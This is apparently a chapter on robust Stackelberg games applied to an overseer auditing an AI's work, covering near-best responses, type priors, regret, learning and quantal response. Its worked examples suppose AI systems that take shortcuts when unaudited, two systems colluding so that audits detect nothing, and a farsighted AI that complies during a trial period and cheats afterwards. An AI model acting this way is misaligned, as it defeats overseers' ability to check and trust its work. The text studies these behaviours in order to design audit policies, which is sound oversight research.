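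Careless work is worth 0.1 less to the AI than complying, and it is worth 7 to the overseer before audit costs. It is never a best response, so an overseer looking for the standard optimum can ignore it, but a robust overseer must account for it. With δ = 0.1, careless work is just outside the near-best responses, and the overseer is guaranteed 8.9. With any larger δ, it is a near-best response and no audit rate can exclude it. At δ = 0.2, careless work lowers the guaranteed payoff from 8.8 to 5.8.

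Sudden drops like this can occur whenever δ is at or above the gap. In one of the paper's examples, leader and follower each choose among five actions and are paid only if they match. The five matches pay the leader 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and pay the follower c, 2c, 3c, 4c and 1, where c is a small number. The leader can aim for the first match if δ is at most c. Just beyond c it must settle for the second, just beyond 2c for the third, and so on, losing a fifth of the range each time. An overseer in such a game has to know δ very precisely to choose well. More data doesn't always help. Gan and colleagues prove that when δ is at least the gap, for any number of payoff readings there is a game in which every learning method has at least a one-in-three chance of losing half the range.

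The robust rule is also hard to compute in large games. Finding the standard optimum requires solving one linear program for each follower action. A robust leader has to decide which set of near-best responses to allow, and n follower actions have 2ⁿ subsets. The exact method in the paper solves on the order of n² × 2ⁿ linear programs. That is about 100,000 for 10 follower actions, which is manageable, and more than a quadrillion for 40.

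Gan and colleagues show that even getting within 1/(2n) of the best robust value is NP-hard. A fast method for doing so would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems for which most computer scientists think none exists. Their proof disguises a covering puzzle as a game. The puzzle gives a list of triples drawn from 3k items and asks for k triples that include every item exactly once. The leader's actions are the triples, and the follower has three kinds of action:

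- A neutral action is always attractive to the follower and pays the leader 1/k.
- Each item has an action that pays the leader nothing. It stays near-best unless the leader plays triples containing that item with a total probability of about 1/k.
- Each triple has an action that becomes near-best once the leader plays that triple with more than a tiny probability, and it pays the leader exactly that probability.

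To get 1/k, the leader must play each triple either almost never or about 1/k of the time, and must cover every item. A rule that does this is a solution to the puzzle. If the puzzle has no solution, the leader gets little more than half of 1/k.

The paper also gives an approximation scheme, mainly of theoretical interest, whose running time for a fixed accuracy grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. With 10 actions on each side and an accuracy of 0.1, it would have to search around roughly 140 trillion candidate rules, far more work than the exact method's 100,000 or so linear programs. In 2023, Gan and colleagues left open whether a polynomial scheme exists. The mixture from the proof is much more practical. If δ is below the gap, it takes n + 1 linear programs and comes within δ/Δ of the best robust value. The hard cases combine a large margin with a small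 gap, and in those an overseer would probably do better to change the payoffs than to look for a better audit rate.

### Sharing the gain with the follower

In a parallel line of work on pricing, the remedy is to change the payoffs. *Sellers with misspecified models* (Madarász and Prat, 2017) studies a seller who knows buyers' tastes only approximately. She offers a menu of products and prices, and each buyer picks the item he likes best. The paper finds that even a slight error in her model can cause a large loss, and that this loss may not shrink as the model improves.

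Their 2010 working paper, *Screening with an Approximate Type Space*, shows how this happens with an example, given here with convenient numbers filled in. Buyers' types are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and production is free. A basic product is worth 2 to everybody. A buyer of type t above 1 would pay 2 + 4(t − 1) for a version made exactly for his type, and 8 less for each unit of distance between his type and the type the version was made for. A seller who knew every buyer's type would sell the basic product to the lower half of buyers at 2 and charge the others the full value of their own versions, averaging 3 per buyer.

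Now suppose her model lists only types at intervals of 0.01. She offers a version for each listed type, priced at what that type would pay. Almost every real buyer falls between two listed types. If he is a small amount d above a listed type, that version is worth 4d more to him because of his higher type and 8d less because of the mismatch. He would overpay by 4d, so he buys the basic product. If he is slightly below a listed type, that version is an even worse deal. Practically everyone buys the basic product, and the seller averages 2. A finer list doesn't help, because real buyers still fall between the listed types.

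The cause is the same as in the audit game. The menu that is optimal under the model charges each type of buyer as much as possible, which leaves him indifferent between the item meant for him and another that may be far less profitable for the seller. Cutting all prices by the same amount does not remove this indifference, because the buyer's comparison between items stays the same.

Madarász and Prat's repair keeps the same products but lowers each price by a fixed share of the profit on that product. With a share of 10%, the price of the basic product falls from 2 to 1.80, and a version priced at 5 falls to 4.50. A buyer near that version's type now saves 0.30 more by choosing it over the basic product, which outweighs a mismatch that costs him less than 0.04. Nearly all the buyers above type 1 return to the versions meant for them, and the seller earns about 2.7 on average.

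The general argument starts with the 2e step from earlier in this section. If a buyer's value for every item is within e of his value in the model, his comparison between two items is off by at most 2e. Let τ be the share of profit that the seller gives back. A buyer who switches to an item that is less profitable by D gives up an extra discount of τD, so he switches only if τD is at most 2e. This limits the seller's loss from switching to 2e/τ. The discount reduces profit by at most τ, if the largest possible profit is scaled to 1. The sum τ + 2e/τ is smallest at τ = √(2e), where it equals 2√(2e). A comparison with the true optimum uses this bound twice, so the seller's total loss is at most 4√(2e).

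For small errors, this guarantee is weaker than the one for a game with a large inducibility gap. An error of 0.001 gives a bound of about 0.18, whereas a leader with a gap of 0.25 can guard against the same error with a δ of 0.002 and lose at most 0.008. But the seller needs no gap, because she can always use money to make an item more attractive. Madarász and Prat also prove that any method that starts from the model's best menu and then adjusts the prices needs some form of profit sharing. If the discounts don't grow with profit, then in some cases the loss doesn't shrink to zero as the error does.

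The same idea can deal with careless work in the audit game. Suppose audits reveal the quality of a job, and the overseer keeps the audit rate at 0.25 but pays the AI 14% of the value of each audited job, with nothing for shortcuts. Complying is then worth 0.35 to the AI on average, careless work 0.145 and the shortcut 0, so both alternatives are more than 0.2 below compliance. If each unit paid to the AI costs the overseer one unit, the overseer is guaranteed 10 − 1 − 0.35 = 8.65, compared with 5.8 from the best audit rate alone. In training, the payment would be a reward signal that costs almost nothing to issue, so the overseer could lose less than 0.35. This works only if the overseer can use audits to distinguish careless work from good work, and if the AI responds to the payment as the overseer expects.

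### Several followers at once

With more than one follower, the leader has to consider how they respond to each other as well as to the rule. In *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, the followers play a game among themselves after the leader commits, and that game may have several equilibria. The followers may strictly prefer an equilibrium that is bad for the leader, so the usual argument for optimism, that an indifferent follower might as well help the leader, no longer applies.

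The robust leader in the paper plans for the worst case over near-equilibria as well as exact ones. In a near-equilibrium, no follower could gain more than a small amount ε by changing its own behaviour. The leader's value is the limit of what it can guarantee as ε shrinks to zero, which can be lower than its guarantee against exact equilibria alone. Because ε shrinks to zero, the value accounts for the choice between equilibria and for arbitrarily small errors, but it doesn't allow for an error of a fixed size, whereas δ does. The paper's method for computing the value is partly heuristic, and a rigorous solution remains an open problem.

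A two-agent version of the audit game illustrates the danger. Two AI systems do the same jobs, and an audit compares their outputs, so it detects a shortcut only if the other system complied. If both comply, either one would get 1 − 4p by switching to the shortcut, and an audit rate of 0.30 deters this with the usual margin of 0.2. If both take the shortcut, audits find nothing. Each system then gets 1 and would drop to 0 by complying, so this is an equilibrium at every audit rate, including p = 1. A robust overseer would have to assume a payoff of 0 or find a way to check one system without relying on the other.

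## Choosing between a prior over types and a worst-case set

A margin protects against small errors, but an overseer may also be unsure between versions of the AI that differ a great deal. Suppose training might have produced a system for which an undetected shortcut is worth 3 instead of 1, with the penalty still at −3. At audit rate p, a shortcut brings this system

(1 − p) × 3 + p × (−3) = 3 − 6p,

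so it complies only from p = 0.5. Treating the difference as a general payoff error of 2 would require a margin δ of 4, and no audit rate provides more than 3. The overseer does better to plan for two separate types: an ordinary AI, which gains 1 from an undetected shortcut, and a tempted AI, which gains 3.

The overseer can assign each type of AI a probability, or it can list the types it considers possible and look for a rule that performs acceptably against all of them. *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2017) presents these as two responses to the same problem, that an optimal strategy is only as good as the model of the game behind it.

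### A prior over types

In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the follower knows its own type and the leader has only a prior, which is a probability μ(θ) for each type θ. The leader chooses the commitment x that maximizes

Σ μ(θ) × u_l(x, a_θ(x)),

where the sum runs over all types and a_θ(x) is type θ's best response, with ties broken in the leader's favour.

Let q be the probability that the AI is tempted. If the audit rate p is at least 0.25 but below 0.5, only the ordinary AI complies, and the overseer's expected payoff is (1 − q)(10 − 4p). If p is 0.5 or higher, both types comply and the payoff is 10 − 4p. Both payoffs fall as p rises, so the choice is between p = 0.25, which yields 9(1 − q), and p = 0.5, which yields 8. The two are equal at q = 1/9, or about 11%. Below that, the overseer does better with p = 0.25, even though a tempted AI would cheat on every job.

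An overseer who believes that q is 0.05 audits a quarter of jobs and expects a payoff of 8.55. If q is really 0.3, it gets 6.3, when auditing half the jobs would have given it 8. The opposite mistake, believing q is 0.3 when it is 0.05, loses less, because the overseer gets 8 instead of 8.55. If the believed and true values of q are on the same side of 1/9, such as 0.2 and 0.7, the overseer still picks the best rate.

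Higher stakes lower the switching point. If each shortcut were worth −50 to the overseer instead of 0, auditing a quarter of jobs would earn 9(1 − q) − 50q, and the switch would come at q = 1/59, or 1.7%. With shortcuts worth 0 again, adding a margin of 0.2 for each type barely moves the switching point. The two audit rates become 0.30 and about 0.53, and the switch comes at 10.6%.

### Finding the best rule when there are many types

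For a single type, the leader can solve one linear program per follower action, a method that Conitzer and Sandholm published in 2006. With several types, the leader needs a program for every combination of responses. The audit game with two types has four:

- Both comply. This requires p ≥ 0.5 and earns at most 8.
- Only the ordinary AI complies. This requires p between 0.25 and 0.5 and earns at most 9(1 − q).
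- Neither complies. This requires p ≤ 0.25 and earns 0.
- Only the tempted AI complies. This would require p to be at most 0.25 and at least 0.5, so no rule does it.

Each new type multiplies the number of combinations, so fourteen types of burglar choosing among four houses give 4¹⁴, or about 268 million, linear programs.

No fast method is likely to avoid this growth in every game, because the problem is NP-hard. In *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala show how to encode a well-known hard problem, finding the largest group of points in a network in which no two are linked, as a Bayesian Stackelberg game. Each point becomes a type, and the leader can never get two linked types to behave well at once. With τ types, a leader can secure 1/τ of the best possible payoff by picking a type at random and optimizing against it alone. Letchford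 and colleagues prove that no fast method can guarantee a much better share unless P = NP, even if the follower has only two actions.

In practice, solvers do much better than the worst case. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, introduced a method called DOBSS, which puts all the types into one optimization problem. It gives each type θ a number v_θ for that type's best achievable payoff and, for each action j, a switch y_θj that is 1 if the type chooses the action and 0 otherwise. Exactly one switch per type is on, and every action must satisfy

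0 ≤ v_θ − u_θ(x, j) ≤ (1 − y_θj) × M,

where M is a very large number. The left-hand inequality makes v_θ at least as large as the payoff from any action. If an action's switch is on, the right-hand side is 0, so that action's payoff must equal v_θ and the action is a best response. For the tempted AI, switching on compliance forces v to be 0, and since v must also be at least 3 − 6p, the audit rate has to be 0.5 or more.

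The leader's expected payoff multiplies rule probabilities by switches, which makes the problem non-linear. Paruchuri and colleagues replace each product with a new variable and add constraints that keep the variables consistent. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, for which good commercial software exists. With fourteen burglar types and four houses, the program needs only 56 switches. In the worst case, the software must still try all 268 million combinations, but it can usually rule out large groups of them at once.

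The DOBSS experiments used random games in which a robot patrols two houses per round and a burglar picks one house to rob. With three houses, the older method handled at most seven types in half an hour, while DOBSS solved games with 14 types in under 10 seconds. With four houses, the older method handled at most five types, and DOBSS solved 14 within 400 seconds on a 2.4-gigahertz desktop. With seven houses, DOBSS also began to exceed the half-hour limit beyond eight types. As a rough measure of the value of commitment, playing the best Nash equilibrium instead lost nothing with two or three houses and almost 8% on average with four. When the paper appeared, Los Angeles International Airport was testing a scheduling system built on DOBSS.

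An overseer who sets a single audit rate doesn't need these methods. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the number of leader actions is fixed, the number of response combinations that some rule can produce grows only polynomially with the number of types. In the audit game each type has one threshold, so with a thousand types the overseer has to compare at most 1,001 rates. The computation becomes hard when the overseer divides its audits among many kinds of task.

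### Guarding against a whole set

A leader without a prior can choose the rule with the best worst case over an uncertainty set of follower types. This is less pessimistic than the maximin value, because every type in the set still best-responds. If the set contains an ordinary and a tempted AI, auditing a quarter of jobs guarantees a payoff of 0 and auditing half guarantees 8, so the overseer audits half, however unlikely it thinks the tempted type is. If the tempted type's probability q were 0.001, auditing half would lower the overseer's expected payoff by almost a full unit compared with auditing a quarter.

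The leader often can't list the follower's types but can give a range for each of the follower's payoffs. Letchford and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the follower wants to match the leader and the leader wants to avoid being matched. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays U | 0, between 1 and 2 | 1, 0 |
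| Leader plays D | 1, 0 | 0, between 1 and 2 |

If the leader plays U less than a third of the time, the follower is sure to play R and the leader gets less than 1/3. Playing U more than two thirds of the time is just as bad. In between, the follower's response depends on its exact payoffs. The leader can guarantee 1/2 without knowing them by playing U half the time, because both responses are then worth the same to her. If she instead assumed that the follower's uncertain payoffs were exactly 2 (for U and L) and 1 (for D and R), she would play U a third of the time and expect 2/3. If they were really 1 and 2, she would get 1/3.

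Worst-case planning isn't generally easier to compute than planning with a prior. Letchford and colleagues prove that, for a finite list of types, no polynomial-time algorithm can determine whether the leader can guarantee a payoff of 1 or only 0, unless P = NP. When the set is given by ranges instead of a list, finding the best rule is NP-hard.

Security games are an exception because of their simple structure. *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich, 2013) gives a fast method for a defender who knows only a range for each of the attacker's payoffs. For any patrol schedule, each target has a lowest and a highest possible value to the attacker. The attacker can be sure of getting the largest of the lowest values, so he might attack any target whose highest value reaches that level. The defender plans for the worst of these possible attacks. To find the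 best schedule, the method tests whether the available guards can guarantee the defender a given payoff, then raises or lowers that payoff and tests again. It solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time that a standard integer program took to solve games with 300 targets.

The same test works in the audit game. If the AI's gain from an undetected shortcut could be anywhere from 1 to 3, the shortcut is worth at most 3 − 6p, while compliance is always worth 0. The shortcut therefore remains a possible response until p reaches 0.5, or just above 0.5 if ties go against the overseer.

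Ranges can exaggerate the danger because they allow every combination of payoffs. Suppose the overseer has two types in mind, one that gains 1 from an undetected shortcut and loses 1 if caught, and one that gains 3 and loses 3. Both comply from p = 0.5. Separate ranges for the gain and the loss would also allow a type that gains 3 and loses only 1, which complies only from p = 0.75. The overseer's guarantee would fall from 8 to 7 because of a type it never considered possible. Letchford and colleagues study a version of the problem that links payoffs to one another, which could exclude such combinations. However, they show that fast methods then cannot find even approximate solutions.

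*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead*, by Kroer, Farina and Sandholm, extends the approach to games in which the players take several turns. The leader plans for the worst utility function in the set, and the follower then responds knowing its own utilities. One could instead require a response that is best under every utility function in the set, but such a response may not exist. At p = 0.4, for example, the ordinary AI complies and the tempted one doesn't.

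Kroer and colleagues also cover a follower that looks only a few steps ahead and uses a rough scoring rule to judge the positions it can see. The leader knows the scores only within ranges. An AI on a long task might be in this situation if the audit comes at the end. It would see the gain from a shortcut, but the penalty would affect its choice only through the scoring rule. With such ranges for payoffs or scores, the leader's problem can be written as an integer program about as large as the one for a fully known follower.

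A leader can also define the set by behaviour instead of utilities. In *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2023) plan against all behaviour in which no follower could gain more than ε by deviating. They show that a large enough ε covers misjudged utilities, imperfect maximization and followers that care about later rounds. In a simulated economy, a tax policy trained this way raised welfare by up to 15%, even when the taxpayers differed from those in training. But for followers that care about later rounds, the ε in their result is larger than the largest payoff at stake. In the audit game that is more than 3, and no audit rate protects the overseer from an error of that size.

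### Minimax regret and the AI that no audit deters

Suppose the overseer also considers an undeterrable AI, which gains 1 from a shortcut whether or not an audit catches it. This type cheats at every audit rate, leaving the overseer with 0.

| Audit rate | Ordinary AI | Tempted AI | Undeterrable AI | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
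| 0.5 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The worst case is now 0 at every rate, so maximin ranks all the rules equally and gives the overseer no reason to audit. Minimax regret still distinguishes between them. A rule's regret against a type is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff the overseer could have had if it had known the type, which is 9 for the ordinary AI, 8 for the tempted one and 0 for the undeterrable one. At p = 0.5, the regret is 1 against the ordinary AI and 0 against the others, and no other rate has a smaller maximum. The undeterrable type doesn't affect the choice because no rule would have done better against it.

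*Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2014) proposed minimax regret for security games in which payoffs are known only as ranges, because it is less conservative than maximin.

Minimax regret is still sensitive to unlikely types that the overseer could deter only with a high audit rate. Suppose we add an AI that gains 27 from an undetected shortcut. It complies only if p is at least 0.9, and the overseer gets 6.4 at p = 0.9. The regret from auditing half the jobs is then 6.4, while the largest regret at p = 0.9 is 2.6, so the criterion now recommends auditing 90% of jobs. This reduces the overseer's payoff from an ordinary or tempted AI from 8 to 6.4, even if the probability of the extra type is one in a million.

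A prior can handle both additions. If the tempted type has probability q and the undeterrable AI has probability r, auditing a quarter of jobs yields 9(1 − q − r) and auditing half yields 8(1 − r). The overseer should audit half if the tempted type makes up more than a ninth of the deterrable cases. A type with a one-in-a-million probability has practically no effect.

### Guarding against all priors near a chosen one

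A leader who has a prior but doesn't fully trust it can plan for the worst prior close to it. Suppose the overseer's best guess for q is 0.05 and it wants to allow for an error of up to 0.1. The worst case is then q = 0.15, where auditing a quarter of jobs earns 7.65 and auditing half earns 8, so it audits half. If it allowed for an error of only 0.05, the worst case would be q = 0.10 and it would audit a quarter. With no allowance for error, this method is the same as using the prior, and with a large enough allowance it becomes worst-case planning over the listed types.

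This approach is called distributionally robust optimization. Sinha cites 2022 work by Ananthanarayanan and Kroer that applies it to a leader's uncertainty about the follower's utilities. *Strategic Decision-Making Under Uncertainty through Bi-Level Game Theory and Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) uses Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The leader minimizes its expected cost under the worst distribution within a distance ε of the observed data, while constraints ensure that the follower responds optimally.

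Wasserstein distance also covers small errors in the types themselves. Take a prior that gives the ordinary AI 95% and the tempted AI 5%, and let the allowance ε be 0.1, measured in units of the AI's gain from an undetected shortcut. At p = 0.25, the guarantee is 0, because raising every ordinary AI's gain from 1 to 1.001 makes all of them cheat and uses almost none of the allowance. At p = 0.30, the ordinary AI complies unless its gain exceeds about 1.29. The allowance can push 35% of the probability past that point, which leaves a guarantee of about 5.3. At p = 0.5, the threshold is 3, and the allowance can push only 5% of the probability from 1 past it. The tempted AI was already at that threshold and adds another 5%, so 10% cheat and the guarantee is 7.2. If the prior were exactly right, the overseer would earn 8.36 at p = 0.30 and 8 at p = 0.5, so choosing p = 0.5 would lower the payoff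 by 0.36 in that case but raises the guarantee from about 5.3 to 7.2.

### Types as dispositions of an AI system

Burglars come from a population, and the police can in principle count how many of each type they meet. An overseer who asks whether a particular AI system is tempted has no such population, because every copy of the system shares the disposition its training gave it. A q of 0.05 is then a degree of belief that can't be checked against a frequency. Earlier models and other training runs are some guide, but a new system may differ from them in the respects that matter.

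The main argument for a worst-case set is that there are few data here to support a prior. Nguyen, in *A Unifying Methodology for Confronting Uncertainties in Security Games*, says that the choice between the two approaches generally depends on what data are available, and Kiekintveld and colleagues add that experts find it easier to give a range than a full distribution. But someone still has to decide where the set ends. Including the AI that gains 27 raises the audit rate from 0.5 to 0.9, and the only sensible reason to leave it out is that it is very improbable. A set therefore relies on judgments of probability too, but only for deciding what to include.

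Kiekintveld and colleagues' experiments support this reply. They tested their interval method on games in which the attacker's payoffs followed a known distribution, using ranges centred on the average. The interval method did better than the leading distribution-based method when the payoffs were uniformly distributed and slightly worse when they followed a bell curve. Ignoring the uncertainty gave poor results throughout. But they tried eight widths for the ranges in each setting and kept the one that performed best under the true distribution, which an overseer without a distribution couldn't have done.

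Another argument for a worst-case set is that copies of an AI system share dispositions. Bad outcomes average out over many encounters with a population of burglars, but if there is a 5% chance that every copy of an AI system is tempted, auditing a quarter of jobs has a 5% chance of earning nothing on any of them. A supporter of priors can answer that the payoffs should reflect how bad this would be. With damage of −50 per shortcut, a 5% chance is well above the switching point of 1.7%, so an overseer using the prior would audit half the jobs without any worst-case reasoning.

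The best argument for a prior is that it can take account of evidence. If a series of evaluations lowers q from 0.3 to 0.05, an overseer with a prior can halve its audit rate, whereas an overseer with a worst-case set has to keep auditing half the jobs until it can rule out the tempted type. However, the evidence comes from the system in question, which may behave differently when it matters. That is a reason to let evaluations move q less, and perhaps not to let them lower it below 1/9.

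In a game this small, the overseer can avoid most of the dispute by first working out the value of q at which the best rule changes, which is 1/9. If every value of q that it takes seriously is on the same side of 1/9, the same rule is best for all of them. If its range runs from 0.02 to 0.3, auditing half the jobs loses at most 0.82 compared with the best rule for the true q, while auditing a quarter could lose 1.7. Auditing half therefore seems better, and the overseer can reach that conclusion from its range without knowing q exactly.

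### Learning the types through repeated play

An overseer that sees the AI do many jobs may be able to learn q. Its regret is the total payoff it loses over T rounds compared with using the best rule for the true distribution from the start. With a good learning method, regret grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. For example, if regret grows with √T, a hundred times as many rounds lead to only ten times the regret.

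Personnat and colleagues achieve regret that grows with √T for a leader who knows each type's utilities but not how common each type is. If the leader learns the followers' types after each round, regret is on the order of √(min(L, nK) × T), ignoring logarithmic factors, where L is the number of leader actions and each of the n followers has a type drawn independently from K possibilities. They prove that no method can do substantially better. If the leader sees only the followers' actions, regret still grows with √T, but the factor multiplying √T can be much larger. With a single follower, that factor is at most about K.

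Letchford and colleagues show how a leader can infer the distribution of types from observed actions. For each type, the leader finds two rules between which only that type changes its action. The change in behaviour between the two rules gives that type's share. In the audit game, the overseer could compare the share of shortcuts at audit rates of 0.49 and 0.51. Both types comply at audit rates above 0.5, so an overseer who starts there for safety never learns that q is low.

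The results are much worse if the leader doesn't know the types' utilities either. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the leader sees only actions, regret can grow exponentially with the number of bits needed to represent the follower's payoffs. With 32-bit numbers, the bound is on the order of 2⁶⁴. In the paper's hard cases, the follower does something useful only under a tiny range of rules, and every rule outside that range produces the same feedback. The audit game doesn't have this structure, because an overseer can raise the audit rate until the shortcuts stop.

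If the leader also learns each follower's type after the round, Bollini and colleagues bring regret back down to the order of √T. Their method estimates how common each type is, maps the responses of the types that are common enough to matter, discards rules that clearly perform too poorly, and repeats these steps with half the tolerance. Getting this feedback from an AI system would require a reliable way to read its disposition after each job, which would already solve much of the overseer's problem.

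Both papers assume that each round's type comes independently from a fixed distribution and that the follower maximizes only its payoff in the current round. Balcan and colleagues, whom both papers cite, relax the first assumption by allowing types to appear in any order, provided the leader knows their utilities. The second assumption rules out a follower that fakes its type to get a more lenient rule later. Letchford and colleagues exclude such deception by imagining a new follower in every round. An overseer usually faces the same system repeatedly until the developer retrains it, which may change its disposition.

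*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the follower is short-sighted. The follower has one fixed type, drawn from a known prior, and plans over all the rounds. A well-known result in pricing is that a seller can't profit from what she learns about such a buyer, because he will refuse good offers to keep future prices low. The paper finds that pricing is unusual in this respect, since in randomly generated games the probability that the leader can beat every fixed rule approaches one as the number of types grows. To do so, the leader has to commit in advance to how the rule will depend on the follower's behaviour.

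In the audit game, for example, suppose the overseer commits to auditing a quarter of jobs until it catches a shortcut, and half after that. An ordinary AI complies throughout and earns the overseer 9 per job. A tempted AI gains 1.5 on average from each shortcut at the lower rate, but loses the chance of further gains if caught. Those further gains are worth at most 6, and each shortcut carries a one-in-four chance of losing them, so its best plan is always to cheat immediately. On average, the overseer catches it within four jobs and gets 8 per job afterwards. If q is 0.3, this policy beats a constant audit rate of 0.5 over any run of 14 jobs or more, but does worse if the developer retrains the system every ten jobs.

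The policy helps only an overseer who plans with a prior. Against a tempted AI, it does up to 32 worse than auditing half the jobs from the start, so an overseer who cares about the worst case would keep the constant rate. Albert and colleagues find more generally that learning usually helps a leader who maximizes expected payoff and usually doesn't help one who maximizes the worst case. If the overseer instead used the first 20 jobs as a trial and then fixed the audit rate for the next thousand, a farsighted tempted AI would comply during the trial and cheat afterwards. Because the policy's move to the higher rate is permanent, an ordinary AI that takes one shortcut by mistake and gets caught leaves the overseer 1 worse off on every later job.

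## Planning for a follower that makes mistakes

Every type in the previous section picks the action that is best for it. Real followers also make mistakes, and the margin δ allows for these only crudely. With δ = 0.2, the overseer plans as if the AI might well take a harmful action that is 0.19 worse for it than its best action, but would never take one that is 0.21 worse. Quantal response replaces this cutoff with probabilities. The follower may choose any action, but it chooses actions that are worse for it less often.

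Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey brought this idea into game theory in 1995. Under a commitment x, a quantal follower chooses action j with probability

q_j(x) = exp(λ × u_f(x, j)) / Σ_k exp(λ × u_f(x, k)),

where the sum runs over all the follower's actions and λ (lambda) expresses how rarely it errs. At λ = 0 the follower picks at random, and as λ grows its choices approach the best response. If one action is worth d more to it than another, it chooses that action exp(λd) times as often. The leader looks for the x that maximizes

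Σ_j q_j(x) × u_l(x, j).

The leader needs no assumption about ties, because the formula gives a definite probability for every action.

### The audit game with a quantal AI

Complying is worth 4p − 1 more to the AI than the shortcut, so a quantal AI complies with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λ(4p − 1))). The overseer's expected payoff is this probability times 10 − 4p. At p = 0.25 the two actions are worth the same to the AI, so it complies half the time, whatever λ is. The standard rule therefore gives the overseer an expected payoff of 4.5 instead of 9, even if the AI almost never makes a mistake when one action is clearly better.

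Auditing more often uses more resources but makes shortcuts rarer. At the best audit rate, p, the AI takes the shortcut with probability 1/(λ(10 − 4p)), and the overseer's payoff is 10 − 4p − 1/λ. For λ = 20, the best rate is about 0.31 and the payoff is 8.7. For λ = 5, the best rate is about 0.43 and the payoff is 8.1, with a shortcut on roughly one job in 40. For λ = 1, the best rate is about 0.71 and the payoff is 6.2, with a shortcut on about one job in seven.

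The table shows what each of these rates earns if the overseer has λ wrong.

| Audit rate | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 20 | Exact best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 if the tie goes the overseer's way |
| 0.31 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| 0.43 | 5.6 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 0.71 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

An overseer who plans for λ = 5 loses at most 0.7 compared with the best rate for the true λ. A rate just past the tie gives much less protection. The rate of 0.2575, which breaks the tie against an exact best responder, earns the overseer only 5.8 at λ = 20.

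### A cutoff or a probability

Researchers at the University of Southern California developed most of the practical methods while working on patrol schedules for Los Angeles airport. *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) introduced COBRA, which plans for the worst response within a cutoff ε, as Gan and colleagues later did with δ. Setting ε to 0 gives the standard solution, and a large enough ε gives the maximin rule.

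COBRA also includes a psychological assumption called anchoring. People who know little about a set of possible events tend to treat them all as equally likely, and they are slow to move away from this view. In COBRA, the follower responds to a mixture of the true rule and an even split over the leader's actions, with weight α on the even split. In the audit game, an AI with α = 0.2 would perceive a true audit rate of 0.25 as 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.30. The overseer would get the margin of 0.2 without running more audits, but there is no margin if the AI reads the rate correctly.

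Pita and colleagues tested COBRA on 218 people who played 2,960 games. Three pirates guarded eight doors, and each player chose one door to rob after seeing the rewards and penalties for both sides. Payoffs ran from −10 to 10 and ε was 2.5, which put three or four doors within the cutoff. In one payoff table, when players could see the exact probability that each door was guarded, a version of COBRA averaged −0.33 for the pirates. DOBSS, which assumes exact best responses, averaged −2.19, worse than maximin. In only 12.5% of those games did players choose a door that gave the pirates at least the payoff DOBSS predicted.

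COBRA's results depended on how α was tuned. In another payoff table, where players could again see the exact probabilities, DOBSS beat every version of COBRA in the original test, and COBRA overtook it only after Pita and colleagues tried another value of α. The theory behind anchoring suggests that α should be zero when players can see the exact probabilities, but the best values were often well above zero. Perhaps α was partly making up for some other error in the model.

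Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, replaced the cutoff with quantal response. Their algorithm, BRQR (best response to quantal response), has three steps:

1. Collect people's choices against several known patrol schedules and find the λ that makes those choices most probable.
2. Put that λ into the leader's problem above.
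3. Search for the best schedule from 300 random starting points and keep the best result, because the problem can have several local optima.

Data from 80 online workers playing 35 games gave an estimate of λ = 0.55, and data from the COBRA experiments gave 0.76. In new experiments with seven payoff tables and at least 80 players per game, BRQR beat maximin on all seven tables, DOBSS on six and COBRA on five, counting only statistically significant differences. One payoff table shows how a hard cutoff fails. One of its targets offered the attacker a reward of only 1 and a penalty of −10. COBRA left this target outside the cutoff and guarded it at most 5% of the time, but about 10% of players attacked it anyway, and the defender lost 6 each time they found it unguarded.

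These values of λ don't transfer directly to another game, because multiplying all of the follower's payoffs by five divides the λ that describes the same behaviour by five. Players in these experiments faced payoffs that spanned 20 points, while the AI's payoffs in the audit game span 4. A person with λ = 0.76 in the guard game would therefore correspond roughly to an AI with λ = 3.8 in the audit game. The overseer's best audit rate against such an AI is about 0.47, which gives the overseer a payoff of 7.8.

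### Capping the loss

Estimating λ requires data on the follower, which a defender often lacks. In 2012 Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed a method called MATCH that does without λ. The leader sets herself a payoff target γ that she must reach if the follower best-responds. If j\* is the best response, every other action j must satisfy

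γ − u_l(x, j) ≤ β × (u_f(x, j\*) − u_f(x, j)).

A deviation may take the leader below her target by at most β times the follower's own loss from deviating. The smaller the follower's loss, the less the mistake can hurt the leader. The method picks the rule with the highest γ. At β = 0 the leader gets the same worst-case guarantee as under maximin, and with a very large β she gets the standard solution.

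A shortcut reduces the overseer's payoff to 0, so with β = 9 the target can be at most 9(4p − 1). It must also be at most 10 − 4p. The two limits are equal at p = 0.475, where a shortcut lowers the AI's payoff by 0.9 and the overseer's by 8.1. With β = 2, the overseer would have to audit every job.

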